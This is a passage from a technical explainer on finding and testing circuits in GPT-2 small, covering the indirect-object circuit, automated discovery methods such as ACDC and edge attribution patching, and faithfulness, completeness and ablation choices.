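| S-inhibition: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" | Brings the name and the location to the end of the prompt |
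| Name mover: 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover: 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |

According to this account of the circuit, the information about the repetition is at the second "John" before layer 7, where it can't yet affect the next word. The S-inhibition heads move it to the final "to". There it becomes part of the name movers' queries, which then match the first "John" poorly, so most of the attention on names goes to "Mary". The name movers copy "Mary" to the output, which raises its logit, and the negative heads cancel part of that increase.

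If the second "John" is changed to "Mary", the duplicate-token heads at that position attend to the first "Mary", and the induction heads attend to "and", the token after it. The S-inhibition heads then carry a signal to avoid "Mary", and the name movers attend to "John". Zhang and Nanda directly observed that the name movers kept their usual attention pattern, except that the two names were exchanged.

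The circuit has 26 heads. The table lists 18 of them, and the other eight are backup name movers, which matter mainly when the regular name movers are disabled. Each head counts as part of the circuit only at the position where it performs its function, so the circuit includes 1.1% of the model's head-position pairs.

### Where human judgement entered

The researchers looked for a behaviour that a short rule could describe, which favoured a clean result. Their averages also hide failures. *GPT-2 sometimes fails at IOI* reports testing GPT-2 small on about 9 million prompts, which covered the combinations of names, places and objects in the original templates, with the giver named first. The model preferred the wrong name in 1.348% of them, and the failures clustered on particular names. When Lisa gave something to Katie, the average logit difference was only 0.02, compared with 1.82 when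 Lisa gave something to anyone else. The description of the circuit does not explain why Lisa and Katie are harder than Mary and John. GPT-2 medium, a larger model in the same family, had a failure rate of only 0.044%.

The choice of contrasting prompts also affects which heads a search finds. Zhang and Nanda tried to recover the main classes with ordinary activation patching, counting a head as found if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. When they changed only the second "John" to "Mary", they found seven of 13 heads, missing two of the three name movers and both duplicate-token heads. When they instead changed the first "John" and "Mary", almost every version of the method found all three name movers. Every head they found by changing the second name was already in Wang and colleagues' circuit, but a researcher who used only that contrast would have described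 a much smaller circuit.

The choice of measure can also hide heads. Changing the second name lowered the average probability of the original answer to 0.03, so a head that lowers it further could have almost no visible effect. Zhang and Nanda missed head 11.10 when they measured probability but found it when they measured the logit difference.

Choosing which heads to include also requires a cut-off for effect size. For the backup name movers, Wang and colleagues set it at 2% of the logit difference and acknowledged that the choice was arbitrary. They report that the exact selection makes little difference to the circuit's behaviour, and another version of their abstract counts 28 heads instead of 26. But their list of eight backups has since become a reference standard. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, score their own method for finding backups by whether it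 recovers those eight heads. A method could therefore score lower on that test for ranking highly a head that fell just below the original cut-off.

Some of the labels have stronger evidence than others. Tests of the weights support the claim that the name movers copy names, and interventions show that these heads affect the answer. Interventions also show that the duplicate-token heads supply a position signal, but the claim that they detect repeated tokens in general rests on attention patterns. Wang and colleagues say they didn't have time to check whether the duplicate-token heads' query and key matrices match identical tokens, or whether their value and output matrices copy position. They also say they don't understand the S-inhibition heads' attention.

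Labels can also be too broad. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent reanalyse the heads of published circuits, including one for the same task in another small model, Pythia-160M. Earlier researchers had called that model's head 2.6 a previous-token head, but when Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 passages of ordinary text, it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The same caution applies to labels in GPT-2 small, where Kissane and colleagues estimate that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles.

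The circuit's biggest omission is the MLPs. Wang and colleagues focused on attention heads because only heads move information between positions, and they left the MLPs running in all their tests of the circuit. In a separate check, removing any single MLP except the first did little damage. Removing the first reversed the sign of the logit difference, and removing all the others together reduced it to −1.1. The 26 heads therefore can't do the task without the MLPs, and Wang and colleagues didn't explain what the MLPs contribute.

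## Finding a circuit automatically

Wang and colleagues chose each path-patching experiment based on the previous one, which made the search slow and hard to repeat on larger models. Automated methods instead test or estimate the importance of every connection in a model. These methods only locate the circuit, so a researcher still has to choose the task, the contrasting prompts and the measure beforehand, and afterwards work out what each head does.

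### The common pipeline

Most of these methods follow the same steps.

1. Represent the model as a graph. The nodes are the attention heads and MLPs, with the token embeddings at one end and the logits at the other. Every component reads the sum of everything written before it, so an edge runs from each component to every later one.
2. Score each edge by how much the answer changes when the signal along it comes from a corrupted prompt.
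3. Average the scores over many prompts.
4. Keep the edges with the best scores.
5. Run the model with all the other edges corrupted, and compare its answers with the full model's.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, a figure that treats each head's query, key and value as separate receivers. For the last step, they set the input of each component v to

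input to v = Σᵤ [ iᵤᵥ zᵤ + (1 − iᵤᵥ) z′ᵤ ]

where zᵤ is the output of an earlier component u in the current run, z′ᵤ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and iᵤᵥ is 1 if the circuit includes the edge and 0 if it doesn't. They then compute the circuit's faithfulness with the same kind of fraction as in activation patching, (circuit − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted). A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than the model on corrupted prompts. This tests whether the behaviour survives damage to everything outside the circuit. It doesn't test damage to the circuit's own heads.

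In the last step, many studies keep too many edges by including every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges.

Besides indirect-object identification, three tasks recur in tests of these methods:

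- Greater-than: complete "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a number above 41. The corrupted prompt has a start year ending in 01.
- Subject-verb agreement: continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" and not "is". The corrupted prompt has "key".
- Docstring: supply the next argument name in the written description of a Python function. The usual model is a four-layer transformer without MLPs.

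### Removing edges one at a time

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known search algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which is modelled on the way people search by hand. ACDC starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each component, it corrupts the incoming edges one at a time, running the model after each change and measuring how far the predictions have moved from the full model's. If corrupting an edge increases that distance by less than a threshold τ, ACDC leaves the edge corrupted for the rest of the search. Otherwise it restores the edge.

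The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σₜ p(t) log [ p(t) / q(t) ]

where p(t) is the full model's probability for token t and q(t) is the reduced model's. It is zero only when the two sets of predictions are identical. The threshold limits the damage from each removal but not the total. With τ at 0.05, a hundred removals that each add 0.01 would all go through, and together they would add 1.0.

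On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 edges of GPT-2 small, all of which earlier manual work had found. On the indirect-object task, one run returned nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found. That run took eight minutes on a single A100 GPU, with 50 prompts and a simpler graph that gave each head a single input. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours.

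To judge ACDC over a range of thresholds, Conmy and colleagues compared the edges it selected with those in circuits that people had found by hand. They plotted the share of the hand-found edges that ACDC recovered against the share of other edges that it wrongly included, and reported the area under the curve. An area of 1 is perfect, and random guessing gives about 0.5.

| Task | KL divergence, corrupted prompts | Task's own measure, corrupted prompts | KL divergence, zero ablation |
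|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.539 |
| Greater-than | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.701 |
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.906 |

The 68-edge result came from the setting in the middle column, at one particular threshold, so someone who didn't already know the answer could easily have missed it. Zero ablation did worse than corrupted inputs on all three language tasks, but better on two small transformers that Conmy and colleagues compiled from known programs, where the right circuit is certain. On those transformers, ACDC found the circuit perfectly with zero ablation and did poorly with corrupted inputs.

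The choice of measure affects which heads a search keeps. A search that maximises the logit difference discards negative name movers, because removing them raises it. Some of the circuits that Conmy and colleagues found this way had logit differences above 15, about four times the full model's. KL divergence penalises excess confidence, but even with this measure the negative heads appeared only when the threshold was very low. The circuit then had 443 edges and included heads, such as 9.2 and 11.11, that Wang and colleagues had not reported. ACDC can also miss backup paths, because when either of two heads is enough, it discards the first one it tests.

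The docstring task shows a problem with treating circuits found by people as the correct answer. ACDC has its highest area under the curve on this task, yet the reference circuit, which has 37 edges, can't do the task by itself. Its mean logit difference is −1.6, against 0.48 for the full model. The ACDC circuit that most resembles it has 34 edges and a logit difference of −1.7. With a lower threshold, ACDC kept 258 edges and reached 0.58. The 34-edge circuit ranks higher when circuits are judged by agreement with the human one, although on average it gives the wrong argument name a higher logit than the correct one.

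### Estimating all the effects at once

Testing edges individually takes a lot of computation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) say that exact scores take two runs of the model per edge per prompt, which comes to about 65 million runs for GPT-2 small and 1,000 prompts. ACDC also needs at least one run for every edge it tests.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces these runs with an estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, adapted it from a method by Neel Nanda. It relies on the gradient, which gives the change in the measure per unit of change in each number that a component receives. One backward pass through the model computes the gradient for every component. The estimated effect of corrupting the edge from u to v is then

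score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥM

where M is the measure and ∇ᵥM is its gradient with respect to the input of v.

For example, suppose a head's output has only two numbers, (2.0, 1.0) on the clean prompt and (0.5, 1.4) on the corrupted one. Corruption changes them by −1.5 and +0.4. If the gradient at the receiving head is (1.2, −0.5), the score is

(−1.5 × 1.2) + (0.4 × −0.5) = −2.0

so EAP predicts that corrupting this edge would lower the logit difference by 2.0. The first factor depends only on the sender and the second only on the receiver. Two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts therefore supply everything needed to score all 32,491 edges. For 1,000 pairs that is 3,000 passes.

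The estimate often wrongly assumes that the measure changes linearly as the signal goes from clean to corrupted. Syed and colleagues found that EAP's scores on the docstring task correlated weakly with the true effects (R² = 0.27) and overestimated them by a factor of about two. EAP still beat ACDC at recovering the circuits found by humans on two of three tasks. The researchers suggest using EAP to discard most edges and ACDC to test the rest, which worked better on the docstring task than EAP alone.

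Hanna and colleagues showed that a circuit can contain most of the components in a manually found circuit and still be unfaithful. They took the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the manual indirect-object circuit and ran it by itself. Its faithfulness was 0%. The equivalent circuit for greater-than reached 51%. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP gave a low score to the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP. Missing that one edge can evidently make a circuit fail even if it has nearly all the right heads, since Wang and colleagues had found that removing the first MLP reverses the model's preference between the two names in the indirect-object task.

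### When a single gradient misleads

A gradient describes the effect of a small change, so it can miss a large effect wherever the measure has levelled off. Suppose the measure is the probability of "Mary" when the only alternative is "John". This probability depends on the margin between the two logits:

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−margin))

On the clean prompt the margin is 6 and the probability is 0.998. Corrupting one edge lowers the margin to −6 and the probability to 0.002, so the answer depends on this edge. But the probability barely changes with the margin near 6, where the slope is 0.0025, so EAP predicts a change in probability of only −12 × 0.0025 = −0.03.

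Hanna and colleagues' remedy, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the gradient at several points between the corrupted prompt and the clean one. In the example, five equally spaced points have margins of −3.6, −1.2, 1.2, 3.6 and 6, and slopes of 0.026, 0.178, 0.178, 0.026 and 0.002. The average slope is 0.082, so the predicted change is −12 × 0.082 = −0.98, compared with a true change of −0.995.

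Using the logit difference as the measure avoids this final softmax, but every attention head has its own softmax. A head that already gives one word nearly all its attention barely responds to a small change in its query, even if a large change would move its attention elsewhere.

In a full model, EAP-IG mixes the token embeddings of the two prompts, x for the clean one and x′ for the corrupted one:

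score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥM( x′ + (k/m)(x − x′) ), for k = 1 to m

With m = 1, EAP-IG is ordinary EAP. Hanna and colleagues used m = 5, which makes the method about five times slower, and saw little benefit from more steps. Averaging only the gradients on the clean and corrupted prompts did as well on five of their six tasks, all except subject-verb agreement. EAP-IG also works with KL divergence, which EAP can't use because the full model's divergence from itself on the clean prompt is zero, its minimum, so the gradient there is zero too.

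They also changed how the search chooses edges. Keeping the highest-scoring edges overall often leaves components with no path from the input or no path to the output, which must then be removed. Their version starts with only the logits and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit. It ranks edges by the absolute value of their scores so that it keeps heads like the negative name movers.

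On all six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. The gap was about 0.1 for small greater-than circuits and at least 0.2 for a task that asks which country a capital city is in. On the indirect-object task with the logit difference, though, both methods' circuits levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits built from true patching scores quickly passed 0.8.

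EAP-IG's advantage comes from better identifying the few dozen most important edges, which are the ones a small circuit depends on. Its errors in estimating the size of each edge's effect were close to EAP's, and its ranking of the full list of edges agreed less well with the true ranking. A score from either method is therefore a poor estimate of the effect of corrupting a particular edge, and a claim about a single edge needs an actual intervention.

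### Learning which parts to keep

Both approaches so far score edges more or less in isolation. A third family of methods searches for a good combination. Each component or edge gets an adjustable number between 0 and 1, called a mask, which sets how much of its signal comes from the clean prompt and how much from the corrupted one. Training leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts only the masks, to keep

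(change in predictions) + λ × (amount kept)

as small as possible. A larger λ gives a smaller circuit. At the end the method rounds each mask to 0 or 1.

Subnetwork Probing, an early method that Conmy and colleagues adapted for comparison with ACDC, learns masks for whole components. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) learns masks for edges and reaches much larger models, including CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter coding model. Pruning that model took 32 H100 GPUs. The method is slower than EAP on small sets of prompts, and its circuits for large models can still have hundreds of edges, which makes them hard to interpret.

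Optimisation can also assemble a circuit that the model doesn't use. Conmy and colleagues checked for this by shuffling a trained network's weights, so that it no longer performed the task, and running the searches on the result. A sound method should find nothing in the shuffled network that reproduces the original behaviour. Subnetwork Probing reproduced some of it, especially with zero ablation, which suggests that learned masks are somewhat more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that don't exist.

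Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, use random noise instead of a corrupted prompt. They replace each head's output hᵢ with a mixture,

ĥᵢ = λᵢ hᵢ + (1 − λᵢ) εᵢ

where εᵢ is Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as the head's own outputs across a batch of prompts. Here λᵢ is the head's mask: a head with λᵢ = 0.9 keeps 90% of its normal output. Training pushes all the λᵢ down while trying to preserve the model's predictions, so a head keeps a high value only if noise in its output would do a lot of damage. The circuit consists of the heads that tolerate the least noise. An edge version applies the same mixture to each connection separately.

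In GPT-2 small, IBCircuit recovered the known indirect-object heads better than ACDC, Subnetwork Probing or attribution patching, but ACDC did better on the greater-than heads. Bian and colleagues suggest that a task with many acceptable answers is harder for IBCircuit, their method, to learn. They also treat a higher logit difference as a better result, which is questionable because Conmy and colleagues' circuits could have a logit difference far above the full model's. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, IBCircuit beat EAP with circuits of 30,000 to 70,000 edges. Although these circuits contain at most about 3% of the model's 2.2 million edges, they are still far too large for a person to read.

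The method adds noise to every head at once and selects the combination of values that best suits its objective, so a head's λᵢ depends on how noisy the other heads are. It is therefore not a measure of how robust that head is. Measuring how the behaviour declines as one head gets noisier requires varying the noise in that head while leaving the others alone.

### Comparing the methods

Studies that each choose their own tasks, measures and reference circuits are difficult to compare. *MIB* (2025) presents the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues built to put the methods on the same footing, with a private test set and a public leaderboard. It doesn't ask whether a circuit matches one that people found. It measures faithfulness at a range of circuit sizes and summarises the results in two scores:

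CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

f(Cₖ) is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a proportion k of the model's edges. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, rewards circuits that do the task well, so higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, penalises any departure from the full model in either direction, so 0 is best.

CPR and CMD can disagree. Suppose one method's circuits have faithfulness 0.6, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 at four equally spaced sizes, and another's have 1.3, 1.4, 1.2 and 1.0. Averaged over the four sizes, the first method has a CPR of 0.875 and a CMD of 0.125, while the second has 1.225 and 0.225. The second scores better on CPR but worse on CMD because its small circuits leave out components that work against the right answer. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the report of a competition based on the benchmark,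 recommends CPR for finding what makes a model perform well and CMD for explaining the full algorithm, including its errors. CMD is usually better for studying damage to circuits, since a circuit without its negative heads gives wrong predictions about what happens when those heads change.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that CMD can penalize a method for correctly finding negative components. These components have large scores, so they enter the circuit early and lower its faithfulness before all the components they counteract have been added. The objection has some merit for small circuits, and it is a reason to look at the whole faithfulness curve as well as the CMD value.

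According to Makou and colleagues, the version of EAP-IG that mixes token embeddings performs best on average on the benchmark. A newer method, RelP, which alters how gradients flow backwards through the model, has since done better on some tasks. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested RelP on Llama 3.1, a much larger model than GPT-2 small, and reports that it had the best CMD on three tasks and the second best on the other two. That comparison covers only one model and uses the rival methods' scores from the original benchmark paper.

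EAP-IG is a reasonable default for a first pass because it takes little compute, and exact patching can then check the edges that remain. However, a high benchmark score doesn't guarantee a stable circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard found that small changes in the prompts or settings can produce very different circuits.

### Training models with simpler circuits

All of these methods start with a model that has already been trained. Another option is to train a model whose circuits are easier to find. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which most of the weights are exactly zero. In an ordinary, or dense, model, nearly every component can influence nearly every later one, even if only slightly, so anyone searching for a circuit has to decide which influences are small enough to ignore. Setting a weight to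 zero removes the influence that would pass through it.

Gao and colleagues then cut each model down to the smallest circuit that could still do a task. On average, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar prediction error. Removing only the circuit's nodes severely impaired performance, so the rest of the network couldn't take over for these tasks. This is a stronger result than showing that the circuit is sufficient.

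*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights. These are generally hard to interpret because the same weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. Weight-sparse training is meant to address this problem. The paper reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models are individually interpretable, far more than in dense models.

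A small circuit in a sparse model isn't evidence that GPT-2 or any other dense model does the task the same way. Gao and colleagues try to connect the two by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one. Linear maps, which they call bridges, translate between the two models' internal states, and the training requires text prediction to keep working when some layers come from one model and some from the other. This links the two models' representations, but a claim about the dense model's own heads still needs interventions on those heads.

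## Testing whether the circuit accounts for the behaviour

Wang and colleagues tested their 26 heads for faithfulness, completeness and minimality, three criteria that later work has mostly adopted or disputed. All three use F(C), the average logit difference over many prompts when the circuit C runs normally and every other head is fixed to its average output over the three-name sentences. F(M), the average logit difference for the whole model, is 3.56.

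### Faithfulness, and what an average hides

Faithfulness compares the two averages:

faithfulness gap = |F(M) − F(C)|

The circuit's logit difference is 3.10, which is 0.46 below the model's, so it recovers 87% of it. Wang and colleagues also tested a "naive" circuit with half as many heads (13), leaving out the backup name movers, the negative name movers and the fuzzy heads. Its logit difference was only 0.1 from the model's, probably because it omits the two negative name movers, which lower the right name's logit. So a high faithfulness score doesn't indicate that a circuit contains everything the model uses.

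F averages over prompts before comparing the circuit with the model, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on each of two prompts, and the circuit's is 8 on one and 0 on the other. Both average 4, so the gap is zero, although the circuit is wrong on both prompts. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the percentage of the logit difference recovered by the indirect-object circuit varies widely between prompts. The middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers scored tens of thousands of percent. Such outliers can occur when the model's logit difference is close to zero. On the Lisa and Katie prompts, where the model's difference averages 0.02, a circuit with a difference of 3 would score 15,000%.

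The order of the arithmetic matters for the same reason. If the model's differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.5 and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.5, dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100%, while averaging the percentages for each prompt, 75% and 300%, gives 188%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they averaged the percentages. Scores were also higher on prompts that name the giver first. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) avoids the cancellation by measuring the size of the error on each prompt before averaging.

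### Completeness and minimality

Faithfulness tests leave the circuit's own heads alone, so they can't show whether the circuit survives damage to them. Completeness is the exception among the standard tests, because it removes the same circuit heads from the circuit and from the full model and compares the results. For a set K of circuit heads,

incompleteness(K) = |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

where C∖K is the circuit without K and M∖K is the model without K. A complete circuit has a small score for every possible K. This bears directly on the survival of the explanation, since C∖K is what the circuit description predicts and M∖K is what the damaged model does.

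If K is the three name movers, the naive circuit has no head left that is dedicated to writing the name, while the full model loses only about 5% of its logit difference because the backups take over. Including the backups in the circuit is meant to close that gap. Wang and colleagues report small scores whenever they removed a whole class of heads, but figures in their appendix fit this less well. Removing the name movers there lowers the circuit's logit difference from 2.62 to 2.11, a drop of 19%. The appendix gives 2.62 for the intact circuit, but the main text implies 3.10, and the paper does not explain the difference.

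With 26 heads there are about 67 million possible sets, so Wang and colleagues sampled them. Ten random sets gave small scores. They also built sets greedily, each time drawing ten of the remaining heads at random and adding the one whose removal most changed the circuit's output. Some of these sets had large scores, up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's normal logit difference. One consisted of heads 9.9, 9.6, 5.8, 5.5 and 2.2, which come from three different classes. Wang and colleagues could not say what these mixed sets have in common. The large scores show that the circuit is a poor guide to what GPT-2 small will do when certain combinations of heads are damaged. Because the search was limited, the highest possible score may be above 3.09.

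Minimality concerns heads that the circuit could do without. The score for a head v is the largest change that removing it makes, after the removal of some other set K:

minimality(v) = max over K of |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

The definition needs K because some heads, such as the backup name movers, seem useless until the regular name movers are removed. The table gives the scores for six heads, calculated from the appendix figures using the sets that Wang and colleagues chose.

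| Head v | Also removed (K) | Without K | Without K and v | Score | Share of 3.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 (induction) | 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | 2.12 | 0.97 | 1.15 | 32% |
| 10.7 (negative) | 11.10 | 3.13 | 4.07 | 0.94 | 26% |
| 9.9 (name mover) | none | 2.62 | 2.26 | 0.36 | 10% |
| 9.6 (name mover) | 9.9, 10.0 | 1.91 | 2.11 | 0.20 | 6% |
| 7.3 (S-inhibition) | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 5% |
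| 9.0 (backup) | all name movers and negative heads | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 1% |

Every head in the circuit reaches at least 1%, but this standard is lenient because a head needs only one favourable K to be justified, whereas a single bad K shows that a circuit is incomplete. The absolute value also doesn't show whether removing a head helps or harms the circuit. Head 9.6 passes even though the circuit does slightly better without it once the other two name movers are gone.

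### Why searches miss redundant paths

Wang and colleagues motivate completeness with a model that runs two identical subcircuits and answers correctly if either works, as in a logical OR. The smallest version has two heads, A and B, and outputs 1 if at least one works and 0 otherwise. Any search that removes heads one at a time, as ACDC does, discards the first one it tests, say A, and keeps the other. The resulting circuit, {B}, is perfectly faithful but incomplete, because when K = {B} is removed from both the circuit and the model, the circuit outputs 0 and the model still outputs 1.

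Restoring heads one at a time in a corrupted run finds both A and B if either head alone can produce the behaviour, as in a logical OR. It misses heads that work only together, as in a logical AND. A third arrangement, which *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls an ADDER, sums the two heads' contributions.

| How A and B combine | Corrupt one head in a clean run | Restore one head in a corrupted run |
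|---|---|---|
| OR | No change, head missed | Full recovery, head found |
| AND | Full loss, head found | No change, head missed |
| ADDER | Partial loss, head found | Partial recovery, head found |

Keeping everything found in either direction therefore recovers the redundant path, and the pattern of results identifies the type of gate. Based on the gate type, the behaviour should withstand the loss of one input to an OR gate, weaken if an ADDER gate loses one, and fail if an AND gate does.

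*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* sorts connections in the indirect-object circuit into AND, OR and ADDER gates. The inputs to an AND gate almost always come from components with different functions. OR gates usually join functions in nearby layers. ADDER gates span the longest distances, often combining early functions with later ones and drawing on the MLPs.

Testing one head at a time, even in both directions, can still miss heads that matter. Suppose the answer needs head C together with either A or B. Corrupting A in a clean run changes nothing, because B is still intact. Restoring A in a corrupted run changes nothing either, because C is still corrupted. The same is true of B. A search would have to restore C first and then test A and B again.

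### What replaces the rest of the model

When a circuit runs alone, everything outside it still has to output something. Miller and colleagues list six choices that such a test involves:

- the units of the circuit, such as heads or neurons
- whether the test replaces whole components or single connections
- the replacement value
- the token positions
- whether the test corrupts a clean run or restores a corrupted one
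- whether it intervenes on the circuit or on everything else

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same combination.

For the indirect-object circuit, changing these settings moved the score from the original 87% to above 100% in some cases and below 0% in others. Resampling from three-name sentences gave lower scores than averaging over them, but the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads. Ablating at every token position, instead of separating out the positions the circuit specifies, also lowered the score. Wang and colleagues averaged over about seven sentences per template, and the score rose steadily with more.

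Replacing single connections gave much higher scores than replacing whole heads. This is surprising, because replacing single connections cuts more of the model, including connections between circuit heads that are not part of the circuit. Presumably some of those connections make the right name less likely. Makou and colleagues found that on other tasks, keeping whole components inflates the score instead. For the indirect-object circuit, replacing single connections at specified positions best matches the original hypothesis and gives a median score well over 100%.

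The replacement values can also bias the model's answer. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit in Pythia-2.8B that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Replacing the whole model's activations with averages left accuracy at about 33%, the rate expected from guessing. Resampling activations from the corrupted prompts, which always name an athlete from a different sport, fed a wrong answer into the model, and the circuit's accuracy fell to 0%. This doesn't refute the original researchers, who were trying to find where the recall happens and had not claimed to have the full circuit.

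A compiled transformer shows why there may be no neutral choice of ablation. It calculates the share of tokens so far that are the letter x, and one of its connections carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the circuit has to include the connection, whereas resampling preserves it, so the circuit can leave the connection out. Conmy and colleagues searched with corrupted inputs but judged the results against the zero-ablation circuit, which accounts for their poor results on these models. When Miller and colleagues used a reference circuit based on the same ablation as the search and scored single connections, all three search methods they tried recovered the circuit perfectly.

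They conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. If the components outside an indirect-object circuit are set to zero, the circuit has to include whatever makes the model output a name at all. If those components are instead replaced with their average activations over sentences containing three names, they already supply that, and the circuit only has to choose between the names.

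Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways that a replacement can do harm. Deletion removes information the model needs. Spoofing inserts information that misleads it, either by making one prompt look like another or by contradicting what the intact components report. Only deletion measures what the component contributes. To reduce spoofing, they replace the component's output with the constant that does the least damage:

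a* = the value of a that minimises the average over prompts of D(M(x), M(x with the component fixed at a))

where D is the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions. Zero, the mean and a randomly drawn activation also carry no information about the current prompt, so on average they can't do better than a*. Any extra damage they cause must come from spoofing. There is no formula for a*. *MIB* computes it by starting from the component's mean output and adjusting the values by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps.

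Li and Janson compared the damage on the indirect-object task. The middle column covers single heads and MLPs, and the last column compares the best 1,000-edge circuits they found under each method.

| Replacement value | Damage with a* as a share of damage with this value (median component) | Reduction in a 1,000-edge circuit's error from using a* |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | not compared |
| Mean over the task | 33.0% | 62% |
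| Output on another prompt from the task | 17.7% | 88% |
| Output on the same prompt with random names | 88.9% | 32% |

For a typical component, about two-thirds of the damage from mean ablation and nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation comes from spoofing. Swapping in the component's activation from a matched prompt does far better, which supports the common practice of changing only the names.

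The manual indirect-object circuit also compares better with other circuits when the replacement values are optimal constants. The best circuit of the same size then has an error only 29% lower. With the other replacement values, automated searches found circuits that had fewer edges and 84–85% less error than the manual circuit. Li and Janson take this as evidence for their method, because the manual circuit is based on a detailed study of the mechanism and should score well.

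That argument is reasonable but assumes that the manual circuit is about right. Optimal constants are also learned from the task, and the circuit search learns them alongside the choice of edges. A low error therefore shows that the circuit works when some set of fixed values replaces everything outside it, and those values may not resemble anything the model normally produces.

### Six circuits against chance

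A score of 87% is hard to judge without knowing what an arbitrary circuit would score. Shi and colleagues designed a set of statistical tests to address this problem and applied them to six published circuits: two from compiled transformers, and the induction, indirect-object, greater-than and docstring circuits. Their three strictest tests are as follows.

- Equivalence: the circuit and the model should each outscore the other on about half of the prompts, to within 10 percentage points.
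- Independence: with the circuit knocked out, the remaining model's score on a prompt should be statistically unrelated to the full model's score.
- Minimality: removing an edge should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To get irrelevant edges for comparison, they added random paths to the circuit and removed edges from those.

| Test | Compiled (both) | Induction | Indirect object | Greater-than | Docstring |
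|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Independence | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Minimality | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

The two GPT-2 small circuits fail every test, though equivalence is an odd standard because it counts how often the circuit falls short of the model and ignores by how much. A circuit that is always very slightly worse than the model fails, while one with large errors in both directions can pass. A pass is also weaker evidence than a fail, because it means only that the test found no significant departure from the ideal. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real departure.

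The published circuits are imperfect, but the looser tests show that they are clearly not arbitrary subsets of the model. These tests compare each circuit with 100 random ones, built from random paths between the embeddings and the logits. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits that were 90% of the model's size. The induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits that were 30% of the model's size.

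In knockout tests on the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, replacing the circuit's activations with those from a corrupted prompt did more damage than replacing the entire model's. The effect disappeared with zero ablation. Spoofing is a likely explanation, because replacing only the circuit mixes information from two prompts, while replacing everything produces a coherent run on the corrupted prompt. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from a knockout alone is not enough to judge a circuit.

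Shi and colleagues could also remove about 20% of the indirect-object circuit's edges, and about 50% of the greater-than circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness. This is consistent with the minimality scores that Wang and colleagues reported, because the tests differed. Shi and colleagues removed edges from an otherwise intact circuit, where a connection to a backup head looks useless, while Wang and colleagues could disable other heads first. Someone who wants a compact account of the undamaged model could drop the redundant edges, but those edges may matter after damage.

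### The worst prompts

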